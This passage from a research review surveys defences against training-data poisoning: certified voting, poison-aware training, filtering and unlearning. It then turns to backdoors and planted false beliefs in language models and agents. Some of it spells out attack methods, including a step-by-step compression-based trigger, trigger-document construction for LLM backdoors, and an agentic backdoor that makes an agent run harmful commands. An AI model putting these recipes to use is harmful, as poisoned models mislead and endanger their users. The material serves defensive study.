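Manoj and Blum proved a general version of this for problems with two classes. The defender minimises the worst-case error over every trigger the attacker might use. With enough data, there is a high probability that either the error is low and the model resists all those triggers, or the error stays high and the defender can reject the data as corrupt. The proof assumes that the attacker uses wrong labels, that the defender knows the full set of possible triggers, and that the defender can carry out the minimisation. For neural networks, the search for the worst trigger is only approximate.

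Weng and colleagues' attack doesn't meet two of these conditions. Its labels are correct, so the poisoned pictures don't contradict the clean ones. The sticker is also too strong for the search to add to pictures of other classes, so the model never learns to ignore it there. The size of the trigger probably matters more than the labels, because in Gao and colleagues' tests, a limit on colour changes stopped blended triggers but not patches, even when both came with wrong labels.

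A newer result fits this explanation less well. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) presents Grond, an attack whose trigger is a type of adversarial perturbation, the kind of change adversarial training is meant to resist. In tests on CIFAR-10 with three types of network, adversarial training made the models much more resistant to ordinary adversarial examples but did not reduce Grond's success rate. So a defender can't assume adversarial training will remove every faint trigger.

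The evidence is also mixed for triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined five adversarially trained ImageNet models. One search method still found small patterns that worked more than 70% of the time on the models trained with low limits, though not on the one with the highest limit. The paper concludes that adversarial training helps somewhat but reduces accuracy considerably.

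### Compression and attackers who plan for it

Compression discards fine detail, where many invisible triggers are hidden. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) applied the same compression to all pictures, clean and poisoned. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, success rates fell to 12.53% for a trigger hidden in fine detail and 44.17% for one based on reducing the number of colours. WaNet still worked 77.58% of the time, though only 16.74% of the time on a different network. The success rates of two clean-label attacks on road signs fell to 10% and 17%.

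Li and colleagues then designed an attack that uses compression to create the trigger. Many image formats let the person saving a file give some regions more data than others. The attack works as follows:

1. Divide each picture to be poisoned into a checkerboard of regions.
2. Compress it so that alternate regions keep more detail.
3. Compress the clean pictures evenly.
4. Release the files, which open normally in standard software.

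The slightly sharper and blurrier squares are hard to see, but the model learns to associate them with the attacker's label. The attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, road signs and faces. The attacker needs to control how the files are compressed, so they can't use the attack if the builder collects uncompressed pictures and compresses them all the same way.

A builder who receives compressed files can compress them again, but this gives limited protection. The table shows how often the triggers still worked on road signs after a second round of JPEG compression.

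| JPEG quality | Older trigger, preserved through the first compression | New attack, coarse checkerboard | New attack, fine checkerboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 25.56% | 97.08% | 96.57% |
| 75 | 17.87% | 95.65% | 88.87% |
| 50 | 10.83% | 79.59% | 73.27% |

These settings are much milder than the quality of 10 that works against unlearnable examples, so stronger compression might do better. A simple detector trained on the fine checkerboard reached 71% accuracy, but only 60.5% on the coarse one, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues offer no dedicated defence.

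Unlike adversarial training, compression did not make any trigger more effective in these tests. But a builder who has seen compression destroy older triggers may wrongly trust it against an attacker who has planned for it.

### Combining defences

Adversarial training can also change how well other defences work. Weng and colleagues combined it with spectral signatures, a filter that looks for examples with unusual features. On ImageNet, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 0.1% with normal training, but only from 65.4% to 58.7% with adversarial training. In the CIFAR-10 tests with adversarial training, the filter did no better than picking pictures at random, since poisoned pictures made up 50%, 10% or 5% of the target class and almost exactly the same shares of the pictures it removed.

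Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it, did better in combination with adversarial training. Against a complex trigger on ImageNet, it cut the attack's success rate from 96.3% to 39.8% in normally trained networks and from 49.7% to 4.0% in adversarially trained ones. The reconstructed trigger also looked more like the real one after adversarial training. But in both comparisons, the poison was wrongly labelled for the normally trained networks and correctly labelled for the adversarially trained ones, so the labels may explain some of the difference.

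The best-supported conflict is between adversarial training with a limit on colour changes and small, visible, clean-label patches. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) lists five studies of this trade-off, published between 2020 and 2024, and reports that they generally found adversarial training made models more vulnerable to backdoors. The severity of the conflict depends on the limit, the trigger and the amount of poison. Most of the detailed measurements are from 2020 to 2023 and use small images. More generally, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 backdoor defences and found that their effectiveness varied substantially between set-ups.

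Much less is known about other combinations. *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks* (2023) maps how defences affect risks they were not designed for, and marks several of these effects as unexplored. *Amulet* (2025) notes that adversarial training can worsen privacy and fairness, and that what drives such side effects has yet to be comprehensively evaluated. According to *Landseer* (2026), recent work on combining defences had covered at most two at a time. No published study seems to have tested composite adversarial training together with strong JPEG compression, or either one after a filter such as EPIC, so a defender would have to test these combinations before relying on them.

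## What helps when the attacker's goal is unknown?

The main objection to matching a defence to the attacker's goal is that defenders rarely know the goal. A builder with trusted test images can notice an indiscriminate or availability attack, but Geiping, Fowl and colleagues point out in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) that defenders have no real way of noticing targeted attacks and backdoors. A builder who trains on scraped images therefore has to choose a defence without knowing whether or how anyone has attacked.

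Some defences limit how much a few training examples can change the model, whatever the attacker wants. Others train the model against simulated attacks, or discard any example that behaves unusually. Most of these defences need the majority of the data to be clean, so they don't suit availability poisoning.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, split the training data among many models:

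1. Assign each training example to one of *k* groups, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For pictures, the rule can add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by *k*.
2. Train one model on each group.
3. Show each new input to all *k* models and return the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, return the one with the lower class number.

The rule assigns each example to a group based on that example alone, so adding a poisoned example can't move others into different groups. Training must also be repeatable, so that the same group always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi achieve this by sorting the examples and fixing the random seed.

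Adding or removing one training example changes one group, and so at most one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two votes. This gives a certificate, the number of additions and removals that provably can't change the answer:

- Certificate = (votes for the leading class − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down.
- If the runner-up would win a tie, subtract 1 from the gap before halving it.

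Suppose 250 models classify a photograph. "Dog" gets 160 votes, "parrot" gets 70, and other classes share the other 20. "Dog" leads by 90 votes, so 45 changes could at worst produce a tie at 115 votes each. Ties go to the class with the lower number. If that is "dog", the certificate is 45. If it is "parrot", the certificate is 44, because "dog" still leads by 116 to 114 after 44 changes.

Altering an existing picture counts as two changes, since it removes the original and adds a new version that may land in another group. A certificate of 45 therefore covers 45 added pictures but only 22 altered ones.

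The defender can calculate the certificate from models trained on the suspect data. If the attacker made at most 45 changes, the same procedure on the clean data would also have produced "dog". In that case the poison didn't change the answer, though "dog" may still be wrong.

### What the certificate promises for triggered inputs

A certificate applies to one exact input. If the models classify a picture of a stop sign correctly by a wide margin, this guarantees nothing about a picture of the same sign with a yellow sticker on it. The defender has to run the vote on the picture with the sticker, which will have its own margin and certificate.

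Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, note that voting protects against backdoors only if the trigger wouldn't work without poisoned data. If a large sticker hides so much of a road sign that clean models also misclassify it, the certificate can guarantee a wrong answer, and adding more models doesn't fix this.

### What voting costs

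The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The median certificate is the number of changes at which the vote is still provably correct on half of the test images.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.85% | 76.97% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.36% | 49.54% | 509 |
| German road signs | 50 | 89.20% | 73.94% | 20 |
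| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.16% | 56.39% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.65% | 35.17% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.52% | 23.20% | None |

The largest possible certificate is half the number of models, so more models can give stronger guarantees, but each model then learns from less data. With 250 models, each one sees about 200 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, and votes as lopsided as 160 to 70 are uncommon. Nine changes amount to 0.018% of the dataset, while the gradient-matching attack described earlier alters 500 pictures. On anything harder than handwritten digits, these guarantees cover far fewer changes than an attacker can make.

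Wang and Feizi tested voting on a version of ImageNet with 1.28 million small pictures in 1,000 classes. They made each model narrower as the number of models grew, which reduced training time. Training 16 models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for a single full-sized one. Classifying 50,000 test pictures took longer, at 119 seconds instead of 15. The main drawback was accuracy, which fell from 52.53% with a single model to 35.92% with three and 18.29% with 16. With 16 models, the certificate can never cover more than eight changes.

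Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of models by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. If a model needs 10,000 pictures and the dataset has 50,000, the defender can use five models, which can tolerate at most two changes.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a voting scheme that strengthens the guarantees by using each example in several models. However, according to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is true and the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. Large improvements would then have to come from models that need less data.

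In practice, voting can help well beyond the certified range, because a few poisoned examples often don't change a model's vote. Wang and Feizi put a large black square on some training pictures and gave them wrong labels. With 32 poisoned pictures, the trigger worked 70% of the time on a single model and 23% of the time on a vote of 16 models, each trained on about two of the poisoned pictures. With 384, it worked at least 97% of the time on both. A one-pixel trigger is harder to learn, so voting still helped with more poisoned pictures. With 1,281, that trigger worked 67% of the time on the single model and 0.35% of the time on the vote.

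### Exact guarantees for very small models

Voting certificates are conservative because they assume that one poisoned example is enough to flip a model's vote. They also require training many models rather than one. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* instead calculates the worst possible damage to a single model trained in the ordinary way.

The method combines the attacker's changes, every training step and the final test into one optimisation problem. The problem is *mixed-integer* because some variables are yes-or-no choices, such as whether the attacker changes a given example, while others, such as the weights, can take any value. The solver searches for more harmful attacks and proves upper limits on the harm any attack could do. When the harm from the worst attack found equals the lowest proven limit, the defender knows the exact worst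 case and has an attack that causes it.

This works only for tiny models so far. All the tests used a single linear layer, with 80 to 320 training examples and at most ten features. In the largest test, which involved predicting the progress of diabetes, the solver found the most harmful way to change 50 of the 320 labels by a limited amount. This attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling. When the solver ran out of time on the 100-example problem described earlier, it still gave a valid upper limit.

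The guarantee also applies to only one random seed and one order of the training data. For now, it is mainly useful for checking faster, approximate methods. On these small problems, the existing approximate methods could guarantee only that accuracy would not fall below 0%.

### Differential privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing too much about any one person in its training data. It adds randomness to training so that including or changing one person's data barely affects which model comes out. This also limits how much one poisoned example can affect the model.

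Let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one example. Training is *ε*-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible models:

- probability that training on *D* gives a model in *S* ≤ e^*ε* × probability that training on *D′* gives a model in *S*

Here *ε* measures the strength of the guarantee, and a smaller value is stronger. Now let *S* be the set of models that make the mistake the attacker wants. One poisoned example can multiply the probability of that mistake by at most e^*ε*. A second can multiply it by e^*ε* again, so for *k* poisoned examples:

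- probability of the mistake with poison ≤ e^(*kε*) × probability of the mistake without poison

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove a general version of this for other measures of the attacker's success.

The limit weakens quickly because the factors multiply. Suppose *ε* is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data would make the mistake 1% of the time. Ten poisoned examples could raise this to at most 2.7%, and 30 to at most 20%. With 47, the limit passes 100% and guarantees nothing. The limit doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so this is true whether the dataset has a thousand examples or a billion. Keeping the factor at 2.7 against 500 poisoned examples would require an *ε* of 0.002, which means adding much more noise.

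When Ma and colleagues attacked simple differentially private models, their attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows, though they still worked with enough poison. The usual way to make a deep network differentially private is to limit the size of each example's gradient during training and add noise. Geiping and colleagues tested this method on a network whose last layer the builder retrains. The noisiest setting lowered accuracy from 92% to 70%, and the Bullseye Polytope attack still succeeded 85% of the time. In another of their tests, the method cut a checkerboard trigger's success rate from 70% to 50% but raised a logo trigger's from 80% to 94%. On this evidence, differential privacy is a poor defence against poisoning, though it may still be worth using for privacy.

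### Training on simulated poison

Ordinary adversarial training simulates someone who alters inputs at test time. Geiping and colleagues' version, *poison-aware adversarial training*, simulates someone who alters the training data. The defender does the following with each small batch of training pictures:

1. Randomly assign about three-quarters of the pictures to play the poison. The rest play the targets.
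2. Choose the most common label among the poison pictures as the wrong answer for the targets.
3. Alter the poison pictures slightly so that training on them would push the model towards that wrong answer.
4. Train the model on the altered pictures and the targets, all with their original labels.

Step 3 uses a short version of gradient matching, with five rounds of adjustment instead of 250. The model learns to classify the targets correctly even when nearby training pictures push it towards misclassifying them.

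The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MetaPoison is a targeted attack that simulates several training steps ahead when calculating its poison. The defender simulated gradient matching in every row, whatever the real attack was.

| Real attack | What the builder trains | Success, no defence | Success, defended | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | Whole network from scratch | 90% | 0% | 92.0% | 88.3% |
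| MetaPoison | Whole network from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 86.1% | 78.4% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All layers of a pretrained network | 80% | 8.3% | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last layer only | 55.6% | 3.3% | 86.1% | 87.9% |

Training against one strong attack also protected the model against three others, including a backdoor. Where possible, the attackers in these tests knew about the defence and calculated their poison on a model trained in the same way. That makes the results more convincing than those for many filters, although each success rate comes from only 20 trials. The defence discards no data, but it increased the time to train from scratch from 16 minutes to over four hours.

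The defender still has to guess what kind of change the attacker will make. The version above covers faint changes to the whole picture. To defend against small, visible patches, Geiping and colleagues instead pasted patches of their own onto the training pictures. Patches of random noise lowered the success rate of a checkerboard trigger from 70% to 30%, but lowered that of a Firefox logo only from 80% to 66%. Patches taken from other training pictures worked better, lowering both rates to about 26%. They reduced accuracy by at most about half a percentage point and added no training time.

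### Cleaning data from a few confirmed examples

*SAGE* doesn't need to know which attack produced the poison, but it needs a few examples of the result. For CIFAR-10, the defender starts with 22 checked pictures: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two that an expert has confirmed as poisoned. A network trained on a different dataset turns every picture into features. SAGE then gives each unchecked picture a score:

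- Score = total weight of the confirmed poisons / total weight of all checked pictures

The weight of a checked picture is e^(*τ* × similarity), where similarity compares its features with those of the unchecked picture, and *τ* sets how strongly the closest matches dominate. The defender discards any unchecked picture that scores at least 0.5. Suppose *τ* is 13, and an unchecked picture has a similarity of 0.9 to both poisons and 0.6 to all 20 clean pictures. Its score is 0.83, so SAGE discards it. If its similarity to the poisons were 0.7, its score would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep it.

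In the tests on targeted attacks, SAGE discarded between 769 and 995 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures, or 1.5% to 2.0%. It removed at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average, but 35% to 51% of the discarded pictures were clean. This reduced the success rate of the gradient matching attack from between 75% and 100% of trials to at most 5%. Scoring the whole dataset took four minutes.

Accuracy in the gradient-matching tests fell from about 95% to 90%, which is a lot for a method that discards so few pictures. The neighbour check from the section on targeted attacks discarded even fewer in the same tests, and accuracy fell just as far. A difference in training may therefore explain much of the drop.

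Finding two poisons to start from may be the hardest part. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons with correct labels and slightly altered features. If 1% of the pictures are poisoned and an inspector recognises 14% of those, they would have to examine about 1,400 pictures to find two. SAGE is therefore more useful after an incident, when investigators already have some of the poison, than as a routine check on new data.

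The method also assumes that the remaining poisons resemble the confirmed ones. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, which would weaken them somewhat, but the researchers didn't test this. If two attackers poisoned the same dataset, examples from one attack might not help find the other. All seven attacks tested used correct labels, so it is also unclear how well SAGE handles wrongly labelled poison.

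### Several attacks at once

Most tests of backdoor defences involve a single attack, but anyone can add pictures to the web, so several attackers could poison the same dataset. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) planted seven backdoors in CIFAR-10 at once, each with its own trigger and target class. The triggers included patches, blended patterns and changes to fine detail, and about 8% of the pictures contained one. The model learned all seven backdoors to some degree, and its accuracy on clean pictures was still 91.76%.

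The researchers then tried six existing defences and their own, called BaDLoss. Three of the six were not described earlier in this report. Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and discards the smaller group if the two look distinct. Frequency analysis looks for unusual fine detail, and cognitive distillation looks for pictures in which a very small area determines the model's response.

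| Defence | Average attack success, one backdoor at a time | Average attack success, all seven together | Clean accuracy, all seven together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.20% | 81.12% | 91.76% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.58% | 81.12% | 91.76% |
| Activation clustering | 66.25% | 83.23% | 91.83% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.69% | 46.36% | 90.82% |
| Frequency analysis | 9.90% | 28.52% | 9.84% |
| ABL, modified | 81.34% | 63.87% | 90.73% |
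| Cognitive distillation | 50.54% | 67.15% | 91.04% |
| BaDLoss | 4.02% | 7.98% | 88.43% |

Neural Cleanse fails because seven of the ten classes have a backdoor, so a small trigger is no longer unusual. It cut the success rate of one blended pattern to 2.48% when used against one backdoor at a time, but the same pattern worked 96.74% of the time when all seven were present.

One attack can also make another more effective. On German road signs, a single-pixel trigger worked 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside the other attacks. Alex and colleagues suspect that a patch in the same corner trained the model to respond to that area.

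BaDLoss makes a broader assumption than the other defences. Models learn some backdoors faster than ordinary pictures and others more slowly, so it looks for any departure from the normal pattern:

1. Add 250 pictures known to be clean to the training data.
2. Train a model for 30 epochs and record every picture's loss after each one.
3. Compare each picture's sequence of losses with the 50 most similar sequences from the clean pictures.
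4. Discard the 40% of pictures that differ most, and train a new model on the rest.

Alex and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 7.98% with BaDLoss and 64.48% with other defences. The second figure includes the model with no defence, but the six defences alone average 61.71%, so the conclusion is the same. The comparison is less fair to ABL, because the researchers discarded data and retrained the model instead of using ABL's unlearning stage.

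BaDLoss throws away about 20,000 pictures to remove some 4,000 poisoned ones, so it loses at least 16,000 clean ones. Alex and colleagues warn that it may discard too many examples from rare classes. Even with BaDLoss, one clean-label trigger worked 34% of the time on CIFAR-10, and a trigger hidden in fine detail worked 49% of the time on road signs. An attacker who knows about the defence could try to design poison that the model learns at the normal speed.

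### Unlearning after the fact

If poison gets past every check and somebody discovers it later, the builder could retrain the model without it. *Machine unlearning* is meant to achieve the same result with less computation, by adjusting the finished model to remove the influence of chosen examples. In principle, the attacker's goal doesn't matter, as long as the builder knows which examples to remove.

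*MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with either flipped labels or a backdoor. It assumed the builder had already identified all the poison, which is the easiest case. Even so, the results varied considerably with the type of attack and its settings. One method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 flipped labels but not with 5,000.

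Builders will usually find only some of the poison, and *Delta-Influence* (2024) notes that this makes unlearning harder. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains that full retraining can also fail, because the poison left in the data plants the trigger again in the new model. The paper's method tries to remove the whole backdoor using only the examples the builder has found. It lowered accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for the method it builds on. Unlearning may therefore repair a model after a known attack, but it can't replace checking the data beforehand.

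### What generality costs

The three comparisons in the table give a rough idea of how much worse a general defence performs than a specialised one. In each row, both defences faced the same kind of attack, and the specialised one was well suited to it.

| Attack | General defence | Specialised defence |
|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, last layer retrained | Poison-aware training: 10% success, 88.6% accuracy, 40 minutes | Spectral signatures: 0% success, 92.1% accuracy, 9 minutes |
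| Six backdoors on road signs, one at a time | BaDLoss: 32.7% success, 94.7% accuracy | Neural Cleanse: 9.7% success, 96.9% accuracy |
| Flipped labels on CIFAR-10, vote of 50 models | Ordinary voting: 4 flips certified, 70.2% accuracy | Voting for flipped labels only: 25 flips certified, 90.9% accuracy |

The last row shows how much a defender can gain by ruling out some kinds of attack. If attackers can change only the labels, the pictures are safe to use. Levine and Feizi let every model learn features from all the pictures and split only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models, this version certified half of the test images against 392 flipped labels, and its accuracy was 89%.

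The first row overstates how well the specialised defence works, because Geiping and colleagues gave the filters the exact number of poisoned pictures. Even a defence designed for a particular kind of attack can fail against it. In the same test, Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 75% of the time against the neighbour check, which was meant to stop such attacks.

The result in the second row reverses when the road-sign data contains all six backdoors at once. The attacks then succeeded 89.2% of the time on average with Neural Cleanse and 10.3% with BaDLoss.

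In the first two comparisons, the general defence lowered accuracy by two to four points and stopped fewer attacks. These drawbacks are acceptable when many strangers can alter the data, because a wrong guess about the attack could leave the model almost unprotected. The loss of accuracy can be larger, and was almost 13 points with composite adversarial training. Certificates reduce accuracy the most. Except on simple tasks or against attacks that only change labels, a builder would have to give up a large share of the model's accuracy for a guarantee against a handful of poisoned examples.

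## How do the answers change for language models and AI agents?

A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first *pretrain* it on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. They then *post-train* it, usually by fine-tuning it on example conversations, training it to prefer better answers, and rewarding it for completing tasks that a program can check. Attackers can poison the data used in both stages, but the web text is the most exposed.

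Most of the attackers' goals also apply to language models and AI agents. Availability poisoning matters less, because nobody can alter nearly all the text on the web. The closest match to targeted poisoning is planting a false belief, which makes the model give wrong answers to ordinary questions on one topic.

| Goal | Example | Defences with some supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded output | Corrupted text that makes all answers worse | Filtering or rewriting the training text, testing on trusted tasks |
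| False belief on a topic | False claims about a vaccine | Checking answers against trusted sources, further clean training |
| Hidden trigger | A phrase that makes the model misbehave | Trigger reconstruction, specialised removal training, limits on what the model can do |

A model that writes gibberish only after a certain phrase belongs in the last row, because ordinary tests won't contain the phrase.

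### A near-constant number of documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a larger training set dilutes the poison. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for making good use of computing power. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated every set-up with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

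The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The researchers added the trigger to 300 test prompts and calculated the perplexity of the model's output, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of more than 50 meant noticeably degraded text. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

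The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The last column of the table shows how many documents the attacker would have needed if success depended on the poisoning rate.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | About 830 |
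| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every model size tested. They point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text in their training data. That text also contains no examples of the trigger followed by normal writing, so it probably does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the backdoor behaviour.

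The poisoning rate is therefore a poor measure of safety. Suppose a builder has 10 trillion tokens and is confident that at most 0.0001% of them are poisoned. That still leaves room for about 6,000 poisoned documents of the length used in these tests. Nobody has shown that 250 such documents would still be enough at that scale, but the trend gives no reason to rely on dilution.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. They fitted a formula to the results, where *n* is the number of training examples and *k* is the number of poisoned ones:

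- Attack success rate = 0.86 × *n*^(−0.86^*k*)

For a success rate of 80%, the formula gives about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000, so the attacker needs only about four more examples when the dataset is 100 times as large. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit the data as well, so this one shouldn't be used far outside the range they tested.

These experiments covered simple behaviours: writing gibberish, switching from English to German, and answering requests the model should refuse. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poisoned data and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic safety training.

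### Filtering and degraded output

Poisoned text on the web has to survive several rounds of processing before it reaches a model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted on someone else's web page would survive this processing. They worked on saved copies of pages to avoid harming real sites, and used the filters from Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

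| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and symbols | 28.8% |
| The page passes the check for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality check | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. But 250 of these comments may not be enough to plant a backdoor, because they averaged fewer than 40 words, while Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

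Ordinary filters make poisoning harder mainly because they discard most pages of every kind. They score the quality of whole pages and are not designed to detect attacks. Pages with malicious comments survived filtering 5.5% of the time, compared with 7.2% for pages with their original comments. How a crawler works can matter more than any filter. Poison in online adverts had almost no chance of reaching the training data, because the crawler saved each page before the adverts loaded.

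Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed poison made of gibberish or repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of false claims survived. A fluent false sentence contains nothing obvious for the rewriting model to fix. Filtering and rewriting therefore work better against degraded output than against false beliefs. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before training, or treating pages as riskier if new comments appear between two crawls, but did not test either idea.

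Some people already openly pursue an indiscriminate goal. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to feed AI crawlers corrupted material, including code with subtle errors, in the hope of damaging the models that train on it.

The 250-document result doesn't show that such a campaign would work. Those documents all trained the model to give one response to one trigger, and no clean document contradicted them. Scattered errors in code don't reinforce one another like this, and the model also trains on a lot of correct code. The share of corrupted data probably still matters for this goal, as it did for the classifiers attacked with flipped labels. Subtle errors are harder to filter out than gibberish, but a builder can run some of the code to check that it works and compare each new model with the last one on trusted programming tasks. No published study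 seems to have measured the campaign's effect on a trained model.

### False beliefs and trusted sources

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a popular training dataset that includes medical papers. Even a small amount could produce models that put patients at risk, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by AHRQ, a US government health agency. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that when the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation from 2,000 machine-written articles, the resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content.

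NYU Langone, the hospital system where Eric Oermann led the research, reports that standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned models could still answer exam-style questions, just as a backdoored image classifier can still classify clean images.

One defence checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It uses a *knowledge graph*, a database that stores facts as links between terms, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The defence breaks an answer into such links and flags any that are missing from the graph. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content.

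This approach suits false beliefs because the harm is visible in the answer. The defender doesn't need to know who planted the claim, when, or in how many documents. But about 8% of the harmful content still got through, and the method works only for subjects with a good database. It could also flag a correct answer based on new research if nobody has added the finding to the graph.

The source used to check a model's output also has to be reliable. Many medical knowledge graphs are built from published papers, and Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, investigated whether an attacker could corrupt these graphs with machine-written papers. A checker that draws on the same unvetted literature as the model could confirm the model's mistakes.

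Further clean training may also weaken false beliefs. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model rated a statement favouring the chosen company as more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned each model on clean conversations. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the preference when it made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

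| Parameters | Effect after pretraining | Effect after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

With only 0.001% poison, the effect on the largest model was still 11.2 points after pretraining, but fell to 2.3 points after fine-tuning. This is encouraging for defenders, especially because the largest models lost the most bias. However, these models are tiny by current standards, and a preference between car makers may be easier to change than a detailed false claim about medicine.

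### Does clean training remove a hidden trigger?

Clean training is less dependable against backdoors. Souly and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further clean pretraining weakened the backdoor slowly, while fine-tuning on 2,000 German questions with English answers cut its success rate almost to zero. A similar treatment with as few as 100 examples reduced a backdoor's success rate in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%.

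However, those fine-tuning examples taught the exact opposite of the planted behaviour. A defender who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't write such examples. Real safety training covers many kinds of bad behaviour, but it may not cover the one the attacker chose.

In other studies, whether a backdoor survives later training depends on how the attacker planted it. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean preference training deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026) describes an attack by a participant in a shared training run. When the attacker added the backdoor gradually to a model with one billion parameters, it still worked more than 60% of the time after safety training, whereas safety training erased a backdoor added all at once.

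Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) most directly answer the question Souly and colleagues left open, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that type commands on a computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run a harmful command.

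The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was text that would occur naturally on the intended victim's computer, such as part of a file path. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

| Parameters | Success with a naturally occurring trigger | Success with a rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
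| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures need careful reading, because Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each task and counted a success if any of them produced the harmful command. If each try has the same chance *p* of producing it, the chance of at least one success is:

- 1 − (1 − *p*)³²

A *p* of 8% gives 93%, and a *p* of 0.35% gives about 10.6%. So the 92.7% in the table could mean that the backdoor works about one time in twelve, which would still be useful to an attacker whose trigger comes up repeatedly for many users.

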